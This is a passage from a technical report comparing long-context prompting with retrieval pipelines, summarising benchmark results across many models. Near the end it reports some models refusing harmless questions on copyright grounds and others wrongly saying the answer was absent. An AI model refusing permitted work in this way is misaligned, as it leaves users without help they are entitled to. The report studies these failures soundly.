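The gap also depends on the number of chunks. On the seven LongBench datasets, Gemini scored 37.9 with five chunks, 41.2 with ten and 44.1 with fifty, compared with 45.5 for full text. With fifty chunks, the model received 95 percent as many tokens as the full text contained, which was nearly the whole document with its passages in a different order. The result for ten chunks is more informative, because using ten closed more than two fifths of the gap between five chunks and full text with only 42 percent of the full text's token count.

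### How retrieval fails

The Google DeepMind group looked at questions that the model had labeled unanswerable from the retrieved chunks. They identified four typical reasons by hand, then used Gemini to sort the remaining cases.

Some questions need several searches, with later ones depending on earlier results. To find the nationality of a song's performer, for example, the system must first identify the performer. Other questions, such as what a group thinks about a colleague's departure, are too general to make good search queries. Others are so long and complicated that the retriever can't match them well. Some answers are only implicit in the text. A reader of a space story might work out what cast a shadow behind a ship, although the passage about the cause never mentions a shadow.

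Multi-step questions caused most failures on the Wikipedia datasets, while implicit questions caused most failures on stories and general questions caused most failures on meeting transcripts. The analysis excludes cases in which the model confidently gave a wrong answer.

*Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure on a multi-step question about the debt-to-GDP ratio of the country in whose government Anthony Upko once served. Answering it requires two passages. According to one, Anthony Ukpo (the usual spelling) was a minister and later governor of Rivers State in Nigeria. The other, on Nigeria's economy, puts the ratio at 11 percent.

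A search using the question's words can find the first passage by matching the name. The second is harder to find because "Nigeria" doesn't occur in the question, and a passage about any other country's debt would match just as well. In the test, the model identified the country as Nigeria but answered that the context didn't provide the ratio. Li and colleagues suggest that the retriever missed the sentence or that a chunk boundary separated the figure from the country's name. With the full text, both passages were in the prompt. A second search, this time for Nigeria's debt, would probably have fixed the retrieval failure, which is the same kind as the rail operator's overlooked bulletin.

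This model's output at least indicated that something was missing. When asked for the birthday of the performer of a song that Elvis Presley had recorded, the model with retrieved passages answered May 8, 1940 instead of January 8, 1935, and a user would have had no reason to doubt that date.

Models given the full text made different mistakes. When Li and colleagues asked where a character in a novel had lost his fortune, the model answered "In Gambling" instead of "Paris". It had found the right sentence but answered how he lost the money instead of where.

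### Questions the model could not answer from memory

Language models have been trained on much of the public text behind these benchmarks, so they may answer some questions correctly from memory, without using the documents in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer 67 of the 200 questions in MuSiQue, one of the Google DeepMind datasets, without any document. Such questions shrink the measured gap between full text and retrieval because both approaches get them right. When the researchers removed those 67 questions, full text's lead on MuSiQue grew from 13.7 to 16.3 points.

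Li and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University and Fudan University applied this filter on a much larger scale. Of 19,188 questions from 12 datasets, they kept the 13,628 that GPT-4o got wrong without documents. The filter removed two thirds of the questions in Natural Questions, which is based on Wikipedia, but only 2 percent of those in QASPER. GPT-4o answered 56.3 percent of the remaining questions correctly with the full text and 49.0 percent with retrieval. The table groups the results, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

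| Material | Questions | Full text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (four datasets) | 4,185 | 59.3% | 46.7% |
| Stories, multiple choice (QuALITY) | 2,725 | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| Research papers (QASPER) | 2,674 | 33.1% | 32.3% |
| Books and film scripts (NarrativeQA) | 1,880 | 29.7% | 21.5% |
| Novels (NovelQA) | 869 | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| Dialogues (MultiDoc2Dial) | 158 | 8.9% | 24.1% |
| Exams, courses and mixed reports (three datasets) | 1,137 | 86.5% | 84.8% |
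| **All** | **13,628** | **56.3%** | **49.0%** |

More than half of the overall lead comes from the four Wikipedia datasets. The researchers lengthened their contexts artificially by adding unrelated passages to the relevant ones. Li and colleagues warn that this may put retrieval at an unfair disadvantage, since someone has already selected the relevant text and cutting it up again breaks its continuity. Without these datasets, the lead shrinks from 7 points to 5. Three of the four also consist of multi-step questions, which are hard for retrieval anyway. The fourth, Natural Questions, mostly asks for single facts and shows an equally wide gap, so the padding probably contributes to the lead.

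Tests on artificial contexts can favor either method, depending on how they are designed. In one test, the Google DeepMind group had Gemini find a passkey hidden in irrelevant text. When the question used the word "passkey", retrieval scored 80 percent and full text scored 65. When the question asked for the "special token" instead, retrieval fell to 5 percent and full text scored 69.

Full text and retrieval performed almost equally on scientific papers, which matter most for research support. On QASPER, full text produced 884 correct answers and retrieval 863, but only full text was right on 517 of the questions and only retrieval on 496. Across all the datasets, only full text was right on 2,287 questions, and only retrieval was right on 1,294, almost a tenth of the total.

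The two approaches seem to complement each other, but probably less than these figures suggest. Exact match is a harsh test for free-form answers, and even two runs of the same method would differ in their wording. Li and colleagues therefore also counted how often each method gave the better answer, using F1 to decide where neither was exactly right. By that count, which includes the exact matches, full text did better on 1,011 QASPER questions and retrieval on 762. On the dialogues, this looser measure reversed the result, with full text doing better on 65 questions and retrieval on 58.

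Rules about document types drawn from such tables may not hold generally, since other researchers have arrived at nearly opposite ones. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings of LaRA, a 2025 benchmark, and similar work. By its account, full text suits comparisons, complex reasoning and well-structured documents such as financial reports. Retrieval suits factual lookups, questions the model should admit it can't answer, and loosely structured texts such as novels. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found full text ahead on novels and attributed retrieval's good results on papers to their clear structure.

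The strength of the reader model may explain some of this. In Chen and colleagues' tests on LaRA, full text gave a better answer than retrieval on 18 percent of the questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and on 31 or 36 percent, depending on the settings, with a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Better retrievers and more chunks

Before their main test, Li and colleagues tried six retrieval methods on a sample of 1,564 questions, with GPT-4o writing the answers. GPT-4o answered 20.4 percent correctly with BM25 keyword search and about as many with each of two embedding models, one of them Contriever. A method that searches small windows of a few sentences reached 35.5 percent. RAPTOR did best, at 38.5 percent. It groups similar chunks, has a language model summarize each group, repeats this with the summaries, and then searches summaries and original chunks together.

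Li and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo as the reader, the model that writes the answer. This changed accuracy by less than a point with each of the three retrievers they tested. They conclude that the retrieval method matters more than the reader, but their evidence is uneven because they compared very different retrievers and two closely related readers from the same company. Readers that differ more produce larger gaps. In an October 2026 test with ten retrieved chunks, GPT-5 answered 60 percent of questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash answered 44 percent. A small open-weight Nvidia model answered 28.5 percent correctly on a larger sample of the same questions.

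Still, changing only the retriever produced a gain of 18 points, which shows how much a separable tool can contribute. The ranking also casts doubt on the Google DeepMind result, because that study's main retriever, Contriever, came last. RAPTOR is only partly separable from general models, because it needs one to write the summaries.

The extra stages in multistage retrieval systems may not be necessary. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) compared several methods at the same token budget in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*. Retrieving chunks and putting them back in their original order consistently matched or beat RAPTOR and another multistage system.

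The number and size of the chunks explain why the two groups disagreed in July 2024. *ChatQA 2*, the Nvidia study (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2024), used a newer embedding model and chunks of 1,200 tokens. When given five of these chunks, five of the six models still scored lower than they did with the full text on free-form questions about novels. With more chunks, the strongest models scored higher with retrieval than with the full text on benchmarks of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

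Both groups also used the same set of multiple-choice questions about novels, so their pipelines can be compared. In the Google DeepMind test, GPT-4o got 41 percent right from five chunks of 300 words. In *ChatQA 2*, Llama 3.1 70B, which was hardly a stronger model, got 79 percent right from five chunks of 1,200 tokens. With full text, the two models were almost level, at 76 percent each. The prompts may have differed too, but a 38-point gap that appears with retrieval and not with full text suggests that the retrieval settings caused it. Full text scored far higher than the first pipeline but a few points lower than the second.

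Retrieving more chunks doesn't help every model, however. For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) collected 503 multiple-choice questions from nearly 100 highly educated people, with realistic contexts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Li and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that GPT-4o kept improving on this benchmark as the retrieved text grew to 128,000 tokens, though it did better without retrieval, while Qwen2.5 and GLM-4-Plus got worse beyond 32,000 tokens. The result of testing only one model and one value of *k* can therefore depend on which ones the researcher chose.

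Training can also favor full text in these comparisons. *LongR* (2026) reports that a full-text model was more accurate on LongBench v2 than both single-search and repeated retrieval. The full-text model was specially trained to find and use evidence in long prompts, while the single-search baselines included ordinary Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode turned off, so the training may account for much of the difference.

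### Equal amounts of text

A model given the full text usually gets more text than one using retrieval, and gets it in its original form. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They hid sentences in text from books, following NoLiMa, a benchmark that avoids shared words between question and answer. In one example, the hidden sentence is that Stuart has been a vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. Answering requires knowing that brandade contains fish.

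For each book, the researchers ranked every line by its similarity to the question and kept the fewest top-ranked lines that included all the hidden facts. For a book of a million characters, this took 920 lines, or 217,000 characters. They then compared the model's answers from these lines with its answers from an ordinary book text of 200,000 characters that contained the same facts.

Neither approach won overall. GPT-5 scored 0 to 6 points higher with the retrieved lines at all five lengths, while GPT-4.1 scored 9 to 34 points lower with them. GPT-4o gained 22 points from retrieval at 70,000 characters, lost 25 at 90,000 and gained 28 at 100,000. There's no obvious reason for these swings, and chance could explain a lot of them because each length had at most 32 hidden-sentence placements and questions.

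The test also assumes that the search succeeds, since the number of lines is chosen so that no fact is missing, which requires already knowing where the facts are. It measures whether models read a ranked selection better than continuous text, and for GPT-5 there was little difference.

The need for 920 lines is also a sign of weak ranking. When Banerjee and colleagues added a reranker, 149 lines with a tenth as many characters were enough. For questions that needed only one hidden fact, the reranker put the right line first at every length.

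### A few papers or an open corpus

Among the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, the one using QASPER most resembles literature research. They combined each paper with ten others and rewrote the questions to identify the right paper by an author's surname or two or three words from its title, as a researcher might. The full-text model received all 11 papers, while the pipeline searched the same 11 and passed only three paragraphs to its model. GPT-5 graded each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives average grades, using the better of two retrieval formats in each case.

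| | Answerable, full text | Answerable, retrieval | Unanswerable, full text | Unanswerable, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Full text did better on the 38 questions that the paper could answer, and retrieval did better on the 12 that it couldn't, so their averages over all 50 questions were similar. Some of retrieval's success on the unanswerable questions was luck, because the model tended to reply that there was no answer when the search missed the relevant paragraph. For the same reason, the model with retrieval wrongly gave that reply to 21 to 40 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 13 to 18 percent for full text.

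Banerjee and colleagues treat the refusals mainly as a distortion of the average. In a literature review, however, an invented finding can do more harm than a missing one, and GPT-5, when given 11 full papers, recognized only one of the 12 unanswerable questions. Twelve questions is a very small sample, but two of three open-weight models showed the same pattern on a sample of 50. On 150 answerable questions, all three open-weight models did better with full text.

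Attaching each paper's title to its paragraphs before indexing them recovered part of the loss from searching about 280 papers instead of 11. The share of questions for which the pipeline's top ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence rose from 43.5 to 61 percent. GPT-5's average grade on answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 when it was given the full text of 11 papers. Many pipelines routinely attach titles, so a test without them underestimates how well retrieval can work.

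Nearly all of these comparisons give the model a single document or a small set chosen in advance. This matches the needs of a user who asks about one contract or one novel. But a researcher often has to find the relevant papers among thousands first, and the two approaches can't be compared on that task because only retrieval can search a collection larger than the context window.

Banerjee and colleagues used 609 news articles totaling 1.2 million tokens, more than the current flagship models accept. Each question required two to four facts from different articles. The retrieval pipeline searched all the articles, and its top ten chunks contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82 percent of the questions, but all of them for only 19 percent. For each question, the researchers gave the full-text model only the articles with a necessary fact plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens on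 average.

On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 86 percent correctly when given the full text and 60 percent when given the top ten chunks. With 200 chunks, which contained all the necessary facts for 90 percent of the questions, it answered 76 percent correctly. Even with the full text, GPT-5 both answered correctly and cited every line containing a necessary fact in only 28 percent of cases.

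The researchers warn against using the 26-point gap to decide which approach is better, because it includes the accuracy lost in searching the whole collection. To get 86 percent in practice, someone would first have to pick the right two dozen articles out of 609, which is a retrieval task.

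## What happens to accuracy as more text goes into the prompt

A model with a long enough context window might be able to pick out the relevant documents without a retriever. Lee, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (June 2024), using a benchmark called LOFT. The model receives an entire corpus and has to name the documents relevant to a question or answer the question from them. Specialized systems work on the same questions with the same corpus.

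LOFT keeps most of its questions the same as the corpus grows from 128,000 tokens to a million, so a lower score at the larger size has to come from the added text. Other researchers run similar tests by hiding sentences in texts of different lengths. Some also vary the wording of the question or the kind of text around the answer.

### Corpus-in-context prompting

Lee and colleagues call their format corpus-in-context prompting. The prompt starts with instructions, followed by all the documents, each with a number. Five worked examples come next, each with a question about the same corpus, a short chain of reasoning and the answer. The actual question comes last. The rail operator's prompt would contain all sixty manuals and bulletins as numbered documents, five solved maintenance questions and then the question about door sensors.

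Small changes to this format can substantially lower accuracy. Each document's number appears both before and after its text. A model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so only what it stores for the second number can reflect the document's content. Without the second number, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score on 11 sets of questions fell from 0.64 to 0.59. It fell to 0.55 when each worked example had its own ten-passage corpus instead of the shared one.

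Moving the question to the start of the prompt lowered the average to 0.51. This is a little surprising, since the model could then use the question while processing every document. Putting the question last also suits prefix caching.

### Results at 128,000 tokens

The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Specialized system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
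| Finding documents (13 datasets) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Answering questions (6 datasets) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Querying databases (2 datasets) | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Gemini found documents as well as Gecko, an embedding model trained for search, even though Gemini had no such training. The other two models scored about ten points lower. Each dataset has at most 100 test questions, so a one-point difference between averages is meaningless.

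Gemini did much worse on databases, where it had to work out the answers from tables written as text. In the specialized system, Gemini only translated the question into SQL, a database language, and ordinary database software did the calculation. Without that software, Gemini did relatively well on counting questions and worst on those that required an average. A longer context window would not have removed this weakness, because the tables were already in the prompt.

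For question answering, the specialized system was a retrieval pipeline in which Gecko passed 40 passages to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The averages are nearly tied, but each system scored higher in some cases. The last two columns show Gemini's results with only part of the corpus.

| | Full corpus | Pipeline | Titles only | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
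| TopiOCQA (conversations) | 0.34 | 0.35 | – | – |
| HotPotQA (several steps) | 0.75 | 0.70 | – | 0.33 |
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| QAMPARI (many answers) | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.09 | – |
| QUEST (many answers) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.02 | – |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the questions require. With the whole corpus in the prompt, Gemini could find one fact, write it down in its reasoning and then look for the next, while the pipeline searched only once. QAMPARI and QUEST questions have several answers in different documents, and a system gets credit only for giving all of them. Gecko ranks every passage by its similarity to the question, so it tends to retrieve the whole set.

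The scores for finding documents support this explanation on two datasets. Gemini found all the relevant documents for 42 percent of the MuSiQue questions, compared with 29 percent for Gecko, while Gecko led on QUEST by 54 percent to 30. On QAMPARI, Gemini was slightly better at this, at 61 percent to 57, but still gave fewer complete answers than the pipeline. This is probably because the document-finding test counted only the top five results, while the pipeline could give the model 40.

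The explanation doesn't cover Natural Questions, where full text had its largest lead, 13 points, even though each question needs only one passage. Gecko ranked the right passage first for 99 percent of these questions, so the pipeline's reader almost always had it. Failed searches therefore can't explain the gap, which may come from a difference in instructions or worked examples. Without this dataset, the averages are 0.47 for the full corpus and 0.48 for the pipeline.

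Questions that need many documents are hard for any system because small error rates compound. If a system finds each relevant document with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finds all *k* of them with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. When *p* is 90 percent, the chance of finding them all is 59 percent for five documents and 1.5 percent for the forty that a literature review can easily need.

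### Controls, and the drop at a million tokens

Lee and colleagues checked whether Gemini was using the corpus by testing it with only the documents' titles and numbers in the prompt, and with no corpus at all. Its MuSiQue score fell from 0.55 to 0.23 in the first test and to 0.10 in the second. Gemini could answer 37 percent of the questions in Natural Questions from memory, and the titles added almost nothing to that.

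For finding documents, though, titles were sometimes nearly enough. Gemini found the right passage for 91 percent of the Natural Questions from titles alone, compared with 100 percent from the full text. The search was this easy because Lee and colleagues built the corpus by taking the relevant passages for all the questions and adding random ones until it reached the desired size. Few random passages look like a plausible answer to a given question, whereas a corpus about a single subject contains many near-matches.

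At a million tokens, the corpus for Natural Questions has 6,999 passages instead of 883. Only Gemini had a large enough window, and it became less accurate at both finding documents and answering questions. The questions and relevant passages were the same, so adding random text was enough to cause the decline. Gemini also did worse when the relevant document was near the end of the corpus. Placing the documents for the worked examples there recovered some of the lost accuracy.

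LOFT builds each corpus so that the prompt always contains the answer. Its largest version fills about nine tenths of a million-token window. LOFT therefore tests whether a model can replace a retriever when the whole collection fits in the window, but not when the collection is larger. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real applications may involve millions or billions of documents.

### Why length can hide a fact

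The attention formula from the beginning of this report suggests one reason for the decline. Suppose a single earlier token carries the information the model needs, and its match with the current token scores Δ higher than the match of each of *n* other tokens. Its attention weight is then

$$w=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n}$$

The other tokens each get very little weight, but their total grows with *n*.

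| Weight on the needed token | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match (Δ = 15) | 99.9% | 99% | 77% |
| Weaker match (Δ = 10) | 85% | 41% | 2% |
| Strong match plus one equally strong wrong match | 50% | 50% | 43% |

A model can still find a strong match in a very long prompt, but it misses a weaker one. A single misleading passage reduces accuracy a lot at any prompt length. These percentages only illustrate the tendency, because real models run many attention operations in many layers and can sharpen a match step by step. The percentages still fit the experiments fairly well.

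### Matching words and matching meanings

In the widely used needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. By 2024, good models did this almost perfectly at any length their windows allowed. *RULER* (2024) compared 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and added tasks such as following a chain of references and collecting information from the whole text. Almost all the models had perfect scores on the simple needle test but got worse on the other tasks as the text grew, so the needle test alone is a poor measure of how well a model uses a long prompt. Some models copied passages from the prompt or answered from memory instead of using the relevant text.

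In the simple test, the question and the hidden sentence usually share words, which makes them easy to match. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the shared words. One of its hidden sentences states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of these questions correctly in short texts and 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had in short texts.

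When Modarressi and colleagues asked about the hidden sentence in its own words, the questions became much easier at the same prompt length. When they added another sentence that repeated words from the question without answering it, accuracy fell further. These results show that the models relied heavily on matching words, and that this could lead to wrong answers.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) objects that about 72 percent of NoLiMa's question-sentence pairs require outside knowledge, such as the location of the Kiasma museum, so the benchmark tests that knowledge as well as the ability to find the relevant sentence. GPT-4o's high scores on short texts partly answer the objection because they show that it had the knowledge, but longer texts might still make that knowledge harder to apply. Banerjee and colleagues included a version of the test that avoids this problem by placing the missing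 fact in the text as a second hidden sentence. In another version, the second sentence contradicts a real-world fact, so a model that relies on memory gets the answer wrong.

Chroma, which develops retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in the result, varied how closely the answer matched the question. Its researchers wrote eight sentences that answered the same question with varying directness and measured each one's cosine similarity to the question. For a collection of essays, the similarities ranged from 0.45 to 0.78. They hid each sentence at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths and tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

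In short texts, the better models handled even the sentences least similar to the question well. As the texts grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar sentences. The question and answer were the same at every length, so the question's difficulty can't explain the decline.

Low similarity also makes embedding searches fail, so the mismatch between "door sensors" and "obstacle detectors" can cause trouble in a retrieval pipeline as well as in a long prompt. A retriever with a fixed *k* either passes on the right section or doesn't, while a model with the full text becomes gradually less reliable.

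### Distractors and position

In another experiment, Chroma added distractors, which were passages that resembled the correct answer but did not answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. The distractors gave advice from a college professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a classmate in high school, and advice from the same classmate that the writer no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

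Documents about a single subject contain many such near-misses. In the rail operator's collection, the old interval of 36 months is a distractor for the correct interval of 24 months. Research literature also contains distractors, such as retracted findings, earlier versions of a paper, and similar experiments on slightly different populations.

It is less clear whether the position of the answer matters. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when the answer was toward the end of the corpus. They cite earlier work, on contexts under 10,000 tokens, in which models overlooked information in the middle. Chroma found no notable effect across the 11 positions in its needle test, but when models had to copy a long series of identical words with one exception, they placed the exception most accurately if it came early. On NoLiMa's harder questions, a longer text lowered accuracy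 even when the hidden sentence was near the beginning or the end. Moving important documents around in the prompt is therefore not a dependable remedy.

Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and all 18 models did better than with the original order. Chroma has no explanation for this. The result suggests that a retrieval pipeline loses little by breaking up the text when the answer is a single fact. It does not suggest the same for questions about an argument or a plot.

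In all these tests, the surrounding words could have distracted the models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell even when blank space replaced the irrelevant text, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

### Planted facts and whole books

Asking a model to find a hidden sentence is a poor stand-in for asking it a research question. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gives several reasons, including that the evidence is only as long and complicated as the sentence itself, and that the sentence stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it. The paper instead uses pairs of statements about recent novels, written by people who had read the books. In each pair, one statement is true and the other is a similar but false version. Checking them can require knowledge of the whole book.

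A model that guesses gets both statements of a pair right a quarter of the time. GPT-4o, the best model tested, did so 55.8 percent of the time. Open-weight models that did well on needle tests did no better than guessing. LongBench v2 avoids the same weakness by using realistic documents. But each question in such tests belongs to a particular document, so researchers cannot lengthen the text without changing the task, and it is unclear whether length or difficulty caused a low score.

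### Full history against the relevant passages

Chroma isolated the effect of irrelevant text by removing it from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged 113,000 tokens, and the versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. On 306 questions, every model did significantly better with the short version. Letting the models reason at length before answering improved results with both versions but didn't close the gap.

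The gap was widest for Claude models, mostly because they declined to answer. Asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates, although it did. To a user, this failure looks the same as a retrieval pipeline missing the passage.

In October 2026, *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin) repeated this kind of comparison with two much newer models, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each of its 180 questions includes a long artificial conversation, a new request from the user and four possible responses, only one of which fits a preference the user mentioned earlier. For instance, the correct response to a request for skincare advice depends on the user's earlier remark that they prefer modern products to traditional remedies. The table shows the share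 of correct choices for different versions of the conversation.

| What the model received | Share of the history | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the request | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| The first half of the history | 50% | 36.1% | 48.3% |
| The full history | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Sentences found by embedding search | 5% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| A summary by GPT-5.6-terra | 6% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
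| Only the relevant passages | 1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when a prompt is far below the context limit. Both models scored 15.6 points higher with only the relevant passages than with the full history, a net gain of 28 questions each. The histories had about 32,000 tokens, or 3 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's context window.

Part of the 15.6-point gain may come from a hint about which preference matters, rather than from the shorter prompt. The benchmark's annotations identify the relevant passage, so a model that receives only this passage doesn't have to work out which of the user's many preferences applies to the request. A model with the full history does, and it might fail even in a short conversation. No real system could reliably match the result, because it would need to know in advance where the evidence is.

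The embedding search is a fairer comparison. It was a substitute for the full history at a twentieth of the length, matching its accuracy for Opus 5.5 and coming within 3 points for GPT-5.6-terra, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It did so even though it found at least one relevant sentence for only 61 percent of the questions, so a better retriever could still improve accuracy a lot, even for a model that can easily fit the whole history in its window.

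The full history did better than the shorter contexts on one type of question. In 30 of the 180 conversations, the user mentions a preference and later asks the assistant to forget it. On these questions, the retrieved sentences scored 16.7 points lower than the full history, and the summary scored 33.3 points lower. A short context can include the preference but omit the request to forget it. The rail operator's bulletin is the same kind of case, because its only function is to change something said elsewhere. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few questions, but its cause is clear enough to expect the same problem with corrections, retractions and amended laws.

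### How far newer models have closed the gap

Developers have replaced the simple needle test with harder ones. Google DeepMind researchers introduced one of these, MRCR, and OpenAI later released its own version. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the third. AI Central reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 percent on version 2 of MRCR at a million tokens, while Gemini, apparently version 3.1 Pro, scored 26.3 percent. Both models had million-token windows, so window size is a poor indicator of how well a model can use the window.

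OpenAI's GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of links between points that have meaningless names. In one task, the model must follow the links outward step by step from a given point. In the other, it must list all the points that link to a given point (its "parents"). The blog Agentpedia gives F1 scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

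| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following links, 256,000 tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Following links, 1,000,000 tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Listing parents, 1,000,000 tokens | 83.3 | 97.5 |

Between 256,000 tokens and a million, Opus 4.8 lost 17.8 points and Mythos 5 lost 11.7. Chroma points out that a longer prompt also contains a larger network, so some of this loss comes from the task getting harder. Listing a node's parents requires a single pass through the text, and Mythos 5 now does this almost perfectly at eight times the maximum length in *RULER*.

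The long-context chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 has no test of how accuracy changes as the prompt grows. It reports only ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, and Fable 5 passed 86.3 percent. The work took up to a million tokens of context, but Anthropic gives only an overall score, which doesn't show whether longer sessions went worse than shorter ones.

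Small models handle long prompts much worse than flagship models do. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two open-weight models on NoLiMa. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 17.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.6 to 4.0 percent for Qwen3-4B. On an ordinary question-answering task, the same models lost only about 10 points over that range. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how a model encodes token positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa accuracy at 32,000 tokens to 29.1 percent but barely improved Qwen3-4B's. An organization that runs a small model on its own computers therefore has more reason to keep its prompts short than one that pays for a flagship model.

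A model that scores better on artificial tests won't necessarily do better on questions about real documents. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on OfficeQA, which asks for figures that models must find in old US Treasury bulletins and often combine. Mythos 5 led by 11 to 14 points on GraphWalks at a million tokens, but on the harder part of OfficeQA it scored 67.1 percent to 66.2 for Opus 4.8. Both models got about a third of these questions wrong, even though Anthropic had selected the relevant documents in advance. Calculation errors probably account for some of the wrong answers. The models also worked as agents that could open files, so they may never have had a very long prompt.

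## Experiments that combine retrieval with long context

A pipeline that passes five chunks to the model leaves almost all of a modern context window empty. Passing two hundred would make the search less likely to miss something, but would also add irrelevant text. Other designs decide for each question whether to use retrieval or give the model the full text.

### Twenty models and up to 128,000 retrieved tokens

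In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Leng, Havens and colleagues at Databricks, a data-software company, kept the retriever fixed and varied how much text it passed to 20 models. The models answered 823 questions about company financial reports, Wikipedia and Databricks' documentation, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for six models.

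| Tokens of context | 2,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 58.2 | 77.2 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.6 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 74.8 | 74.1 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.8 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.5 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 59.4 | 58.7 | 42.6 |
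| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 38.3 | 15.0 |

Every model did better with 4,000 tokens than with 2,000. Most then peaked and declined, and the smallest Llama model scored less than half as much with 125,000 tokens as with 2,000. Leng and colleagues count seven models as improving up to about 100,000 tokens. That count is generous, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini peaked at 32,000.

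The best amount of text to retrieve also depends on the collection. For the Wikipedia questions, the top five chunks already contained 99 percent of the relevant material, so anything beyond about 8,000 tokens could only distract the model. The financial reports were much harder to search. One chunk yielded 10 percent of the relevant material, 29 chunks yielded 60 percent and 189 chunks yielded 92 percent, so a model with a small window could not have received most of it.

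Retrieval and a long window are complements here. The three collections contain roughly 22 to 84 million tokens, so even a 128,000-token window holds less than one percent of any of them. Lengthening the window therefore adds almost nothing without a search, but it raised GPT-4o's score by 30 points when combined with one.

Some scores fell for reasons that had little to do with finding the answer. Claude 3 Sonnet increasingly refused on copyright grounds, even when asked who played a *Star Wars* character. DBRX, Databricks' own model, summarized the text instead of answering. Mixtral, asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, repeated the Chinese character for "dream". As Gemini's Wikipedia prompts grew longer, Google's safety filter blocked more of them, and the scores exclude those cases. Leng and colleagues suspect that developers trained these behaviors only on short prompts. If so,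 better training could remove them, which makes them poor evidence of a general limit.

### Better retrievers find more convincing distractors

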